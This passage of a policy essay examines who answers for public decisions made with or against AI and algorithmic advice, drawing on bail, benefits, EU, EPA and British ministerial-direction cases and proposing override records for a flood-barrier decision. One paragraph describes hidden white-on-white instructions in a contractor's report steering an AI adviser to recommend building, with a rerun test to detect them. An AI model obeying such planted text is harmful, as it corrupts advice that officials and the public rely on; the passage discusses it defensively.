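The judges hadn't learned anything new about these defendants, so Albright thinks the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed it. Albright's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. Shulman expects public AI advice to protect officials in the same way.

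Judges could therefore have become more lenient and still have overridden the recommendation most of the time. A judge may end up in the news for releasing someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. The recommendation gave judges some protection from blame, but apparently not enough for them to follow it in most cases. Judges may also worry about their own standing. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

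Albright also cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates halved after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop.

Both Poland and Kentucky required a reason, so the requirement can't explain the difference between them. It probably matters more who reads the reason and what they can do to the person who wrote it. A Polish counsellor answered to a supervisor and knew the ministry might check. Kentucky elects its judges, and nobody above them was likely to punish a bail decision.

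### Whether overrides beat the algorithm

A high override rate is a problem only if the overrides are bad, which is hard to measure in bail cases. Nobody can see whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if the judge had released them.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated what detained defendants would have done if released, using cases from a large city on the US east coast. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, and the lenient judges' cases help to show how the people detained by strict judges would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues then compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants, so they didn't count a judge as mistaken just for being stricter or more lenient than the algorithm.

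On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The good judges were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, but age, politics and experience didn't distinguish the two groups. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and in similar-looking cases. The good judges seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The others were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case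 in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Results from other fields are also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm made worse hires, and another in which doctors who departed from heart treatment guidelines often did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they know more.

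These findings support asking officials to explain overrides, since most of the judges' overrides did harm, but not making overrides too hard, because that would stop the good judges as well. Angelova and colleagues didn't test whether having to explain an override improves it. A duty to explain works only if it discourages bad overrides more than good ones. That seems plausible because a good reason should be easier to write down, though the weaker judges probably thought their reasons were good too.

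### When the advice is wrong

An official who rarely overrides the machine can still be useful if the overrides fall on its mistakes. Some evidence of this comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child abuse see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Staff didn't catch every wrong score, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which probably helped them notice errors.

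American sentencing guidelines turn facts about a case into a recommended sentence, and the people doing the calculation sometimes made mistakes. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, which found that mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges gave.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, is the best-known experiment on whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. They could miss a problem because the aid hadn't flagged it, or follow the aid's instruction when more reliable information contradicted it. People who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

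That experiment took place in a laboratory more than 25 years ago, with an aid that couldn't give arguments for its recommendations as a language model can. Still, it suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Participants were accountable for being right, whether or not they agreed with the aid. IPIC requires caseworkers to explain their decisions only when they disagree with its recommendations, so someone who accepts a bad recommendation doesn't have to explain anything. There is no reason to expect this kind of accountability to reduce automation bias, and it could easily make the bias worse.

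### An example with 100 applications

Suppose officials decide 100 applications for flood repair grants, and the AI adviser gets 10 of them wrong. The ministry could keep no record of overrides. It could have a light duty, under which officials write two sentences about each override and reviewers read some of them. Or it could have a heavy duty, under which officials write a full justification and a manager must approve it. All the figures in this table are invented:

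| Rule | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials always follow the AI | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No record | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Light duty | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Heavy duty | 1 | 0 | 9 |

With no record, officials correct six of the AI's mistakes but add nine of their own, so the ministry would do better to follow the AI every time. The light duty prevents seven of the wrong overrides but also two of the right ones, leaving eight errors in total. The heavy duty prevents the remaining two wrong overrides but also three more right ones, so errors rise to nine.

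Officials are right in 40% of their overrides with no record, 67% under the light duty and 100% under the heavy duty. The rate is highest under the heavy duty because officials no longer try to correct most of the AI's mistakes, so a ministry that looked only at the quality of overrides would choose the wrong rule.

The best rule depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the AI gets 20 out of 100 applications wrong, and officials catch the same share of its errors and make the same number of wrong overrides as before. No record then leaves 17 errors, the light duty 14 and the heavy duty 18, so the heavy duty does worst. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the heavy duty does best. Out of 1,000 applications, no record leaves 98 errors, the light duty 32 and the heavy duty 18. But the AI alone would leave 20, so officials under the heavy duty would add almost nothing.

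These results depend on the assumption that a light duty deters bad overrides more than good ones. If it cut both by two-thirds, officials would make two right overrides and three wrong ones, leaving 11 errors, which is worse than following the AI. A ministry can't know which will happen without trying the rule and checking the results.

### Designing the duty

Officials should have to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it, so that neither choice is easier. In casework, doing this every time would take too long. The ministry could instead ask for reasons in one case in five, which the software picks at random after the official has decided. An override would then take no more work than an acceptance. Under the light duty in the table, officials accept 94 recommendations out of 100 and write reasons for the other six. With random selection, they would write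 20 sets of reasons for every 100 cases. Most overrides would have no reasons on file, but the recorded reasons would come from a fair sample.

An official can now have a language model write a plausible justification for either choice in a few seconds. That would remove much of the extra work that discouraged Polish counsellors from overriding. It would also make the stated reasons less informative, so reviewers would have to check them against the case.

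In an audit, reviewers should therefore decide a sample of cases afresh, without seeing the recommendation or the official's decision. The sample has to include acceptances. Under the heavy duty in the table, officials accept 99 recommendations, of which nine are wrong. Auditing only overrides would reveal no problems, while auditing 200 acceptances would reveal about 18 mistakes. The Home Office's annual check samples the data behind IPIC's features and rules. As the department describes it, the check tests the tool, not whether caseworkers accepted recommendations they should have rejected.

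Audits could also reduce the paperwork for each decision. Caputo proposes that American courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools to a set standard. An agency could reuse one audit across many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases.

The ministry should judge overrides in groups, because even a good official's override can turn out badly. It takes about 100 cases to tell moderate skill from luck, as it does with the adviser's record. If the ministry assigned cases to officials at random, it could compare their results fairly, as Angelova and colleagues did with judges. It could then let the officials who beat the AI override more freely. Angelova and colleagues point out that there may be no single right oversight policy, because people differ so much in skill.

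Grouping decisions also reveals unfairness that no single case would. In Kentucky, judges departed more often from the lenient recommendation for Black defendants with moderate risk, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, though a judge could give a respectable reason for each departure. The same goes for acceptances. In Poland, the state audit office found that the software's rules made single mothers, people with disabilities and people in the countryside more likely to land in the lowest group, a pattern that counsellors who followed the rules never had to explain.

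### From caseworkers to ministers

Some of these findings don't apply to ministers. Polish counsellors didn't have time to write justifications, but a minister's staff can write them. A minister would mind other people reading them. A light duty to give reasons privately might therefore hardly affect ministers, while having to publish the reasons could affect them a lot.

Ministers would probably behave more like Kentucky's judges than Poland's counsellors, because they expect to use their own judgement, have voters to think about, and have more to fear from a visible failure than from a missed opportunity that nobody notices. If so, they would keep overriding the AI adviser often, and a light duty to consult it would be unlikely to make them timid. But if the prime minister's office used their reasons for overriding it to decide promotions, ministers would be in the position of Chinese judges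 who have to explain departures to their court's leadership.

A light duty to give reasons may also become heavier, especially in high policy, where powerful groups look for something to challenge. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American air quality standard for fine particles that changed one number but took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction, although the law requires only a concise statement. Caputo calls part of the burden of such procedures "defensive documentation". If courts could strike down a minister's override for inadequate reasons, lawyers would soon be writing those reasons for the minister.

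Ministers also make too few big decisions for anyone to measure the quality of their overrides the way Angelova and colleagues did for judges. The law gives bail judges a defined aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, but a minister who overrides the adviser may simply have a different aim.

Ministers have a lot of information that an AI adviser lacks, such as what a foreign counterpart said in private or whether the governing party will vote for a bill. That may make their overrides better than those of most judges. But the weaker judges also had information the algorithm lacked, and they used it badly. A minister who has just visited a flooded town may overreact like a judge who has just heard about a violent crime.

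Ministers seem likely to use workarounds like those of the Polish counsellors, and to find them easier, because they can reword a question freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers. If nobody records the earlier attempts, the number of overrides will be as poor a measure of how often ministers disagree with the adviser as Poland's 0.58% override rate was for its counsellors.

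## Who answers for a decision made with or against AI advice

Governments already require some officials to explain why they rejected expert advice. This advice comes from people rather than AI, but decades of lawsuits and parliamentary inquiries show how useful a written reason is after a decision has gone wrong.

### Pfizer and the European Union's scientists

In December 1998 the Council of the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. The Council feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance on to people, which could make related human medicines useless. Denmark had raised the alarm, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish data, found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said the data didn't justify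 a ban. Pfizer sued, partly because the Council had departed from the committee's conclusions.

Pfizer lost in September 2002. Segnana (2002) explains in *The Precautionary Principle* that the court held that the committee only advised and that the Council could reach its own decision. But an institution that disregards a scientific opinion has to explain why, and its reasons must be "of a scientific level at least commensurate with that of the opinion". The Council passed this test largely because it had used the committee's own analysis, though it drew a different conclusion about how much risk to accept.

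*Taking Reasoning Seriously* (Paskalev, 2012) argues that the court checked whether the Council's conclusion followed from its premises and didn't try to settle whether the science was right. Judges who know no microbiology can apply this test.

A minister overriding an AI adviser on a flood barrier could face the same test. A minister who put the yearly chance of a severe flood at 2% instead of the adviser's 1% would need scientific evidence, something like newer tide records. One who accepted the 1% but gave extra weight to damage in a poor town would not, because the court left the acceptable level of risk to politicians. It reasoned that the scientists had no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, which is also true of an AI.

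Paskalev also points out that a stated reason constrains whoever gives it. A regulator that subsidises strawberry farmers for the sake of public health must reconsider if strawberries turn out to be unhealthy, while one that wanted to help rural areas need not. His real example is a genetically modified potato. The European Food Safety Authority found it acceptable for two reasons: it was very unlikely to pass antibiotic resistance to people, and the antibiotics concerned weren't important in medicine. The World Health Organization then listed those antibiotics as very important. The authority kept its opinion, saying that one of the two reasons was enough, and five countries went to court. If the authority hadn't stated its original reasons, nobody could have shown that it had changed its argument.

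AI complicates the Pfizer test, because a language model can write 200 pages in a few minutes and make a minister's three pages look inadequate. Another part of the judgment suggests a way to handle this. When Denmark submitted a new study on live rats, the committee replied that it contained nothing new. The court ruled that this reply didn't count as a scientific opinion, partly because the committee gave no reasons. By the same logic, a minister would have to answer an AI adviser's recommendation, whatever its length, only so far as it contained evidence and reasoning that somebody could check, so a bare "do not fund" would need no answer.

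### American air quality standards

The EPA must consult a committee of seven independent scientists on air quality standards. If the agency's rule "differs in any important respect" from their recommendations, it has to publish its reasons, according to the ruling in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* on FindLaw. Opponents of the rule can then challenge those reasons in a federal appeals court in Washington.

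The EPA lost one such case over its limit on fine particles, which mostly come from burning fuel. In 2006 it kept the yearly limit at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 to 14. According to Legal Planet's *The importance of outside advisors and career staff* (2009), the scientists asked for reconsideration and then publicly questioned whether the agency's head had given their advice full consideration. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the agency because it hadn't adequately explained why 15 was safe, given the risks of short exposures and the evidence of illness from long ones.

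The EPA partly won a similar case over ozone. In 2008 it set a limit of 75 parts per billion, although its scientists had unanimously advised going no higher than 70 (Lazarus 2013). The agency explained that the science about effects at low levels was too uncertain to justify a tighter limit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Agencies May Differ from their Expert Scientific Panels*. In 2013 the court unanimously accepted this explanation for the limit that protects health. It rejected the separate limit that protects public welfare because the EPA had never determined what level of protection the public needed, as Justia's *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013) notes.

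The particle and ozone limits both exceeded the top of the scientists' range by about 7%, so the size of the departure doesn't explain the different results. The quality of the explanation seems to have decided both cases. That is how a duty to explain ought to work, but it took more than two years after the particle decision to get a ruling.

The duty also has less force when the experts disagree. In 2020 the committee couldn't agree whether to lower the particle limit of 12, and the agency's head sided with the members who wanted to keep it. A minister whose two AI advisers disagreed would have the same freedom. After a change of president, the committee reviewed the evidence again and unanimously wanted a lower limit. Most members favoured 8 to 10, and in 2024 the EPA chose 9. Under the next president, the agency asked the court to strike down its own rule. The judges refused in 2026,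 so the reasons one administration put on record held up even after its successor rejected them.

### Written orders from British ministers

In Britain, the most senior civil servant in each department, the permanent secretary, answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. If a minister's plan is beyond the department's powers, improper, poor value or unworkable, the permanent secretary has a duty to object and ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. Once the minister signs it, the minister is responsible. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, wrote in Civil Service World that the order protects officials when they appear before a parliamentary committee.

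The flood barrier would be a natural case for a ministerial direction, since it costs £200 million and prevents only £150 million of expected damage. In a real case, the government wanted to join a $500 million bid for OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company. Prospect's *No minister* quotes the acting permanent secretary's warning that the government could lose the whole investment with no wider benefits. The minister, Alok Sharma, ordered the department to go ahead.

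Directions are rare. Prospect counts 89 between 1990 and about the start of 2021, 39 of them after the May 2010 election. The other 50 came in the first two decades, at about 2.5 a year. The true rate in those decades was probably a little higher, because departments didn't have to tell the Treasury about value-for-money directions until December 1994, according to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament's debates and answers.

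The government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish directions, which allows a rough test of whether publicity changes behaviour. Its online collection, *Ministerial Directions*, contains none from 2011 to 2014. If directions had continued to occur at random at the earlier rate, the chance of a gap this long would have been less than 1 in 10,000. But they resumed in 2015, and there were 19 in 2020 alone, 14 of them about the pandemic (Durrant, 2021, *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*).

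Publicity may have discouraged directions for a few years, but a coalition government also took office in 2010, and two parties watching each other's spending could have had the same effect. Nobody seems to have separated the two causes. It is also unclear whether ministers dropped their worst plans or officials stopped objecting to them. Prospect notes that asking for a direction can damage a permanent secretary's career, while ministers rarely suffer even when the direction proves to be a mistake. Civil servants had clear concerns about a £10 billion health service computer programme and a £469 million fire control project, but nobody asked for a direction on either.

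Northern Ireland is evidence against a large effect. Its ministers issued 105 directions between 1998 and October 2022, compared with 82 by the government in London, five in Scotland and one in Wales, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office. They also need a second approval, usually from the finance minister, and their directions have been published since April 2021. Even so, 69 of the 105 came after January 2020. Excluding the 51 due to the pandemic, ministers still issued directions much more often than before, with 18 in under three years compared with 36 in the previous two decades. The auditors observe that asking for a direction can be a sign of strength, or of an official trying to pass on responsibility.

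The most useful effect of such a warning may go unrecorded. Durrant says that ministers who hear one normally choose another option, so directions record only the cases where the warning didn't change the minister's mind. Some of those ministers were right to go ahead. Durrant thinks Alistair Darling, the chancellor in 2008, made the correct political decision when he ordered officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks.

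Delay and secrecy weaken the system. One direction, about a fired adviser's legal claim, took nine months to become public. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers* (2026), the Treasury said in March 2026 that it doesn't publish information on confidential directions. Outsiders therefore can't be sure the counts are complete. A direction also holds a minister to account only if someone can question the minister about it. When the audit office reported, no committee had examined Northern Ireland's 14 most recent directions, because its assembly wasn't sitting.

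### What changes when the adviser is a machine

An AI adviser could write a complaint as good as the American scientists', but somebody in the ministry would have to decide to release it. A permanent secretary's objection also carries weight because the official may suffer for making it. Software could object to every plan without that risk, and Durrant already worried that each of the 19 directions in 2020 would get less scrutiny because there were so many.

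An AI's objection should therefore have official force only after a person adopts it. In the flood barrier case, the permanent secretary would read the adviser's calculation, have analysts check it, and ask for a direction only if convinced. The minister would then be overriding a named official who can appear before a committee and defend the figures. Britain could do this under its current rules, but it would lose some good advice, because officials who already hesitate to object might also hesitate to adopt the AI's objections.

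An AI adviser is easier to question than a scientist in some ways. Anyone with access can ask it at any time to redo the calculation with a 2% flood risk. But if an inquiry asks it four years later why it recommended against the barrier, it will generate a new answer that may have nothing to do with the original calculation. The vendor may also have replaced the model by then. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend that governments keep each version of a system, so that the same inputs still produce the same output when somebody challenges a decision. They also recommend contracts that stop vendors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. Their advice is about decisions on individuals, but an inquiry into a flooded town would need both measures too.

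Caputo proposes a file on each AI system an agency uses, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions, and a rule for when an update is large enough to require a new public process. He also distinguishes understanding the reasons for a decision from knowing which official is responsible for it. An AI adviser could easily make the reasons clearer while making it harder to tell who is responsible. Everyone could read a clear account of the costs and benefits without learning who chose the question, the data or the model.

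A scientist who gives bad advice loses standing. When an AI model gives bad advice, the loss of standing matters to its vendor and to the official who vouched for it, though not to the model itself.

### Leaning on the advice too much

When a statute gives a decision to one official, the law also stops that official from simply adopting somebody else's view. The classic English example is *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). The housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland, under a policy of refusing such requests whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide. A minister who announced that the department would build flood barriers only when the AI adviser approved would probably make the same mistake, unless Parliament had authorised the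 policy.

European judges have taken a similar view. In *Industrias Químicas del Vallés SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2007), a case about a pesticide ingredient, the European Court of Justice said that even when the European Commission has broad discretion, judges must check whether it examined all the relevant facts carefully and impartially. In a case about the hormone progesterone, summarised on Lexploria, the court faulted a lower court for treating one committee's opinion as binding without explaining why, when other sources disagreed. So judges can fault the Commission for ignoring its experts, but they can't assume that it has to follow their advice.

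Landau and colleagues give the American version. If a law promises treatment that is a "medical necessity" and a program checks five factors, people must still be able to qualify on a sixth. The same would apply to flood repair grants if the law offered them to households in need and the AI only looked at income and water depth.

Under British data protection law, human review counts only if it is meaningful. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. An Austrian court recently considered whether staff were trained in independent assessment, routinely examined the results, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. By that standard, the Home Office would need to show more than a caseworker's click on "accept" in IPIC.

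By contrast, a British act of 2025 allows many more fully automated decisions, which it defines as those without "meaningful human involvement", as long as they don't use sensitive data such as health records. Shoosmiths notes that this weakens the incentive to involve a person before the decision. People keep the right to ask for a human review afterwards.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on oversight, but they apply mainly to uses it classes as high-risk. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system must log events automatically, and the organisation must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

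Software that helps decide who gets public benefits is on the high-risk list, so the flood repair grants would probably be covered. Advising a minister on whether to build a barrier isn't on the list. Even if it were, six months of logs would be little help with a structure meant to last 50 years. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits. The EU's parliament and governments took up the delay in 2026. A ministry that launches an adviser now shouldn't count on the Act as its main safeguard.

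### Who the public blames

Shulman expects AI advice to protect officials who follow it and expose those who don't. Adam Ozer, Philip Waggoner and Ryan Kennedy tested a similar claim in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024). In two survey experiments, representative samples of Americans read about a judge who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm's recommendation. On the whole, following the algorithm didn't reduce the blame people placed on the judge, and rejecting it didn't increase that blame. The algorithm also made no significant difference compared with other sources of advice.

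There were exceptions. People who generally trust elites blamed the judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm. Respondents also assigned more blame to a judge who agreed with it if they thought the judge was abdicating responsibility.

Evidence from medicine partly supports Shulman. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The doctor had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard or unusual care. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less liable than those who rejected it. But when it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly reduce doctors' judged liability.

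If voters judge ministers as the experiment's participants judged doctors, AI advice protects an official best when it recommends the usual choice. This counts against Shulman's vaccine example, because buying enormous quantities of an unproven vaccine was the unusual choice. A government that followed an AI's advice to do it could expect less protection than one that followed advice to wait for the trials. The experiment doesn't rule out some protection, though, and jurors judging one doctor may not think like voters.

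Officials may still act as if following AI advice protected them from blame. Albright's evidence from Kentucky is consistent with judges expecting a lenient recommendation to shield them from some of the blame. If the public blames them just as much, deferring to the algorithm doesn't protect them. The record of ministerial directions suggests that overriding advice carries little risk, since ministers who formally overrode their officials rarely suffered for it. This evidence mostly counts against Shulman's claim today, but none of it tests what would happen if AI advice became as trusted as he expects.

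People can also be blamed for outcomes they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, though, the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after iced-up sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots suddenly had to fly a plane that normally flew itself, and they received much of the blame.

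The analyst who typed the question, or an official with 2.4 minutes to check each flood repair grant, is much more likely than a minister to be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The minister chose to run the department and can refuse the advice. If a ministry can blame the analyst or the official for "failing to exercise oversight", it has little reason to fix the system or hire more staff.

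### Dividing responsibility for the barrier

People should answer for what they controlled, and for what they could have known at the time. The minister controls the choice and the values behind it. The department controls the question, the data, the adviser's settings and the time its staff get to check the output. The vendor controls the model, and the auditor controls which decisions get a second look. Suppose again that the adviser recommends against the barrier:

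| What happens | Minister | Department | Vendor | Auditor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice followed, no flood | Answers for refusing the barrier | Shows that staff checked the estimate | Nothing unless a check finds a fault | Includes the case in its sample anyway |
| Advice followed, town floods | Explains to residents why the refusal was reasonable | Answers for bad data or warnings it left out | Answers for faults and undisclosed changes to the model | Reruns the advice and publishes what it finds |
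| Advice overridden, barrier stops a flood | Gets the credit if the recorded reason holds up | Feeds the flood into the next estimate | Explains the estimate if similar ones have also been low | Checks whether the reason was sound or lucky |
| Advice overridden, no flood for decades | Answers for the £200 million | Answers for construction and overspending | Nothing if the advice was clear | Judges the reason by what people knew at the time |

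People will neglect the first row, because nobody holds an inquiry when a town doesn't flood. An auditor who examines only disasters would miss many wrong refusals.

In the second row, "the AI told me" is only part of the minister's explanation. If the 1% estimate was sound and the department passed on all the warnings, the refusal may have been reasonable and the town unlucky, but the minister still has to answer to the residents. If the department gave the adviser tide records from a broken gauge, the department is mostly at fault, and the permanent secretary should answer for it rather than the analyst who uploaded the file. The vendor is at fault if it changed the model without telling anyone, or sold it as tested on flood forecasts when it wasn't. A contract has to set out these responsibilities beforehand, because afterwards each party will have a reason to blame the others.

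A minister might override an AI adviser that puts the yearly risk of a severe flood at 1% because she thinks the risk is 2%. A severe flood in the first few years is only about twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so it should roughly double the odds that her figure was the better one, which isn't enough to show that the adviser is useless. She deserves more credit if she had evidence of the higher risk than if she acted on a hunch.

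The fourth row is the most unfair to ministers. Even at a yearly risk of 2%, there will probably be no severe flood in a new barrier's first 20 years, and opponents will call it a waste the whole time. If the minister's recorded reason for building it was that damage in a poor town should count for more, years without a flood are not evidence against that reason. Voters can still reject it, and they are the right people to do so.

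Most questions about the decision will come after the minister who made it has left. A flood barrier lasts 50 years, but a minister stays in post for perhaps two, so if a town floods in year 15, its residents will question a minister who had no part in the decision. That minister can answer only from whatever records the department kept. They can't be blamed for a predecessor's refusal, but they can fairly be asked why nobody has looked at the estimate since.

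## Running a consultation and override rule in practice

Britain already has many of the parts of a consultation and override rule for ministers, because flood schemes pass through fixed approval stages and auditors receive summaries of the largest ones. Each step of the rule can fail, usually because someone benefits from avoiding it.

### Which decisions count

The estuary barrier would cost £200 million, so a cost threshold is the obvious way to bring it under the consultation duty. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, which is responsible for flood defences in England, needed the Treasury's approval for schemes costing more than £100 million over their lifetime, according to its *River Thames Flood Alleviation Scheme accounting officer assessment* (2022). A consultation duty could use the same figure, but it should apply to every project above it that somebody asks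 the department to fund. If it applied only to money spent, a minister could refuse the barrier without consulting anyone.

Projects can also grow past a threshold in small steps. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, approved a scheme in Leeds at £86.7 million without needing a minister's approval. The initial design protected against a flood with a 1.33% chance of happening in any year. Extra funding extended this to a 1% flood, and the city council then wanted protection against a 0.5% flood, according to Defra's *Leeds Flood Alleviation Scheme Phase 2 accounting officer assessment* (2021). The rule should therefore apply to the combined cost of all stages. That would also stop a ministry from splitting the estuary barrier into three contracts of £67 million.

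A spending threshold misses regulations, which may cost the ministry little and everyone else a lot. The rule could also cover any regulation that needs a post-implementation review, a check some years later on whether a law worked. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Paul Kissack, Permanent Secretary, DEFRA regarding Defra Post Implementation Reviews* (2026) reports that the ministry published 35 of these in 2025, including eight from a backlog. The other 27 roughly indicate how many substantial regulations it makes in a year. If we guess that it also decides on about ten large projects a year, the rule would cover around 40 decisions annually.

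Applying the rule to everything a minister signs would be a mistake, because there would be too many override records for anyone to read carefully. *Submissions to Ministers* (Barker, 2015) estimates that the forestry service alone sent Defra's ministers just under 25 written requests a year, mostly for decisions. Ten similar bodies would send about 250, in addition to requests from the ministry's own staff.

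The ministry also has to consult the AI adviser early enough for its advice to affect the decision. Flood projects costing more than £3 million go through three business cases, according to the Environment Agency's *Develop an FCERM project business case* (FCERM stands for flood and coastal erosion risk management). The first asks for money to investigate the options, the second reports the results and asks for money to finish the design, and the third asks for the full cost. The ministry should consult the adviser on the second, because few ministers would want to hear an objection after paying to finish the design. On the Thames scheme, the second business case sought approval for £104 million to prepare the third, including some advance work on replacement habitat.

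### Who writes the question

Suppose the adviser recommends building the barrier in three runs out of ten. An official who wants the barrier could ask repeatedly and keep only a favourable answer. Asking five times gives an 83% chance of at least one recommendation to build, and asking ten times gives a 97% chance. Changing the wording each time would probably raise the chance further.

The rule should require the ministry to keep every attempt, including whole conversations, rather than ban repeated questions. AlgorithmWatch supports trying several prompts for any task, because it is hard to predict how a particular wording will affect the answer. Wildberger, the German digital minister, described giving a chatbot his unsorted thoughts, asking for structure and a few more ideas, and then repeating the process, usually four or five times. The last answer in such a conversation depends on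 everything before it, so a record of only the last prompt would be nearly useless.

However, a log covers only the official system. An official could rehearse on a private phone until some wording produced the answer they wanted, then put it to the official adviser once. So someone other than the minister's staff should write the question. At Defra this could be analysts working for the Investment Committee, which approves the biggest business cases and checks them against the tests for spending public money, according to Defra (2026). The analysts might also frame the question badly, or have their own views about barriers, so the minister's office should be able to add its own wording, and the analysts should run each wording ten times. If the two produce different recommendations, the minister will know that the advice depends on the wording.

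The analysts should ask the chatbot for a full answer first, then shorten it and keep both versions. Ministers like their advice on one page, but AlgorithmWatch cites research suggesting that chatbots make more mistakes when told to be concise.

### Which system, and which documents

To rerun the advice later, an auditor would need the model's name and version, its standing instructions and settings, the documents it read and everything it wrote. The ministry can save these records but usually not the model itself, because the company that makes it decides when to retire a version. Blake (2026) told Parliament in *Treasury* that HMT-GPT, the Treasury's own tool for ministers and officials, runs on Claude and ChatGPT. Departments also change suppliers. AlgorithmWatch notes that the Cabinet Office is moving to Google's Gemini, while the Ministry of Justice has a deal with OpenAI to give 2,500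 civil servants ChatGPT.

Keeping old versions running for 50 years is a lot to ask of a software company, so it would be more practical for a ministry to put the same question to a second model that anyone can download, and to store a copy. An auditor could run that copy in year 15. Because its answers vary from run to run, the auditor wouldn't get the original text back, but could see whether the recommendation was typical. A second model also gives the ministry a fallback if a vendor raises its prices, has an outage or falls out with the government. The ministry would still need enough analysts to assess a barrier without AI.

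Someone could also tamper with the documents. A construction company's report might contain hidden instructions, in white letters on a white page, telling the model to recommend building. To catch this, the analysts could rerun the question with each document removed in turn, which takes 140 extra runs for 14 documents at ten runs each. If the recommendation changes when the company's report is missing, the analysts should read that report closely, although the change may have an innocent cause, such as the report containing the only good cost estimate. This test can't detect a document that somebody left out, such as the last two winters' tide records. Outsiders might notice the gap if the ministry published the list of sources.

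### A specimen record

British ministers usually decide on the basis of a submission, a paper that sets out the options and evidence and recommends one option. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes the "sign-off gauntlet" that most submissions go through, which forces a department to agree on a position. If the AI's advice went through the same process, officials would edit out anything awkward, so the advice should be attached to the submission on a separate page that nobody can change.

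It is hard to tell from outside what happens to a minister's response. In March 2026 an MP asked how the prime minister's office keeps information about submissions. The Cabinet Office (2026) replied only that ministers respond in different ways and that long-established processes record what they decide. An override record could look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
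| Decision | On 12 March the flooding minister funded the £200 million barrier, against the recommendation |
| Questions | The analysts' wording and one from the minister's office, ten runs each |
| System and sources | Model and version, standing instructions, settings, saved copies of 14 documents |
| Answers | "Do not fund" in 17 runs, "fund" in 3. Expected damage of £150 million over 50 years, from a 1% yearly chance of a £300 million flood |
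| Warnings | One tide gauge was out of order for two winters. The recommendation reverses if the yearly chance is above about 1.3% |
| Reason | The minister accepts the 1% but counts damage in this town at 1.5 times its cash value because residents are poor, which makes it £225 million |
| Other AI advice | The minister discussed the barrier with a chatbot on a personal phone on 2 March (transcript attached) |
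| What would reopen the decision | Construction bids above £225 million, or a new estimate of the flood risk below about 0.9% a year |

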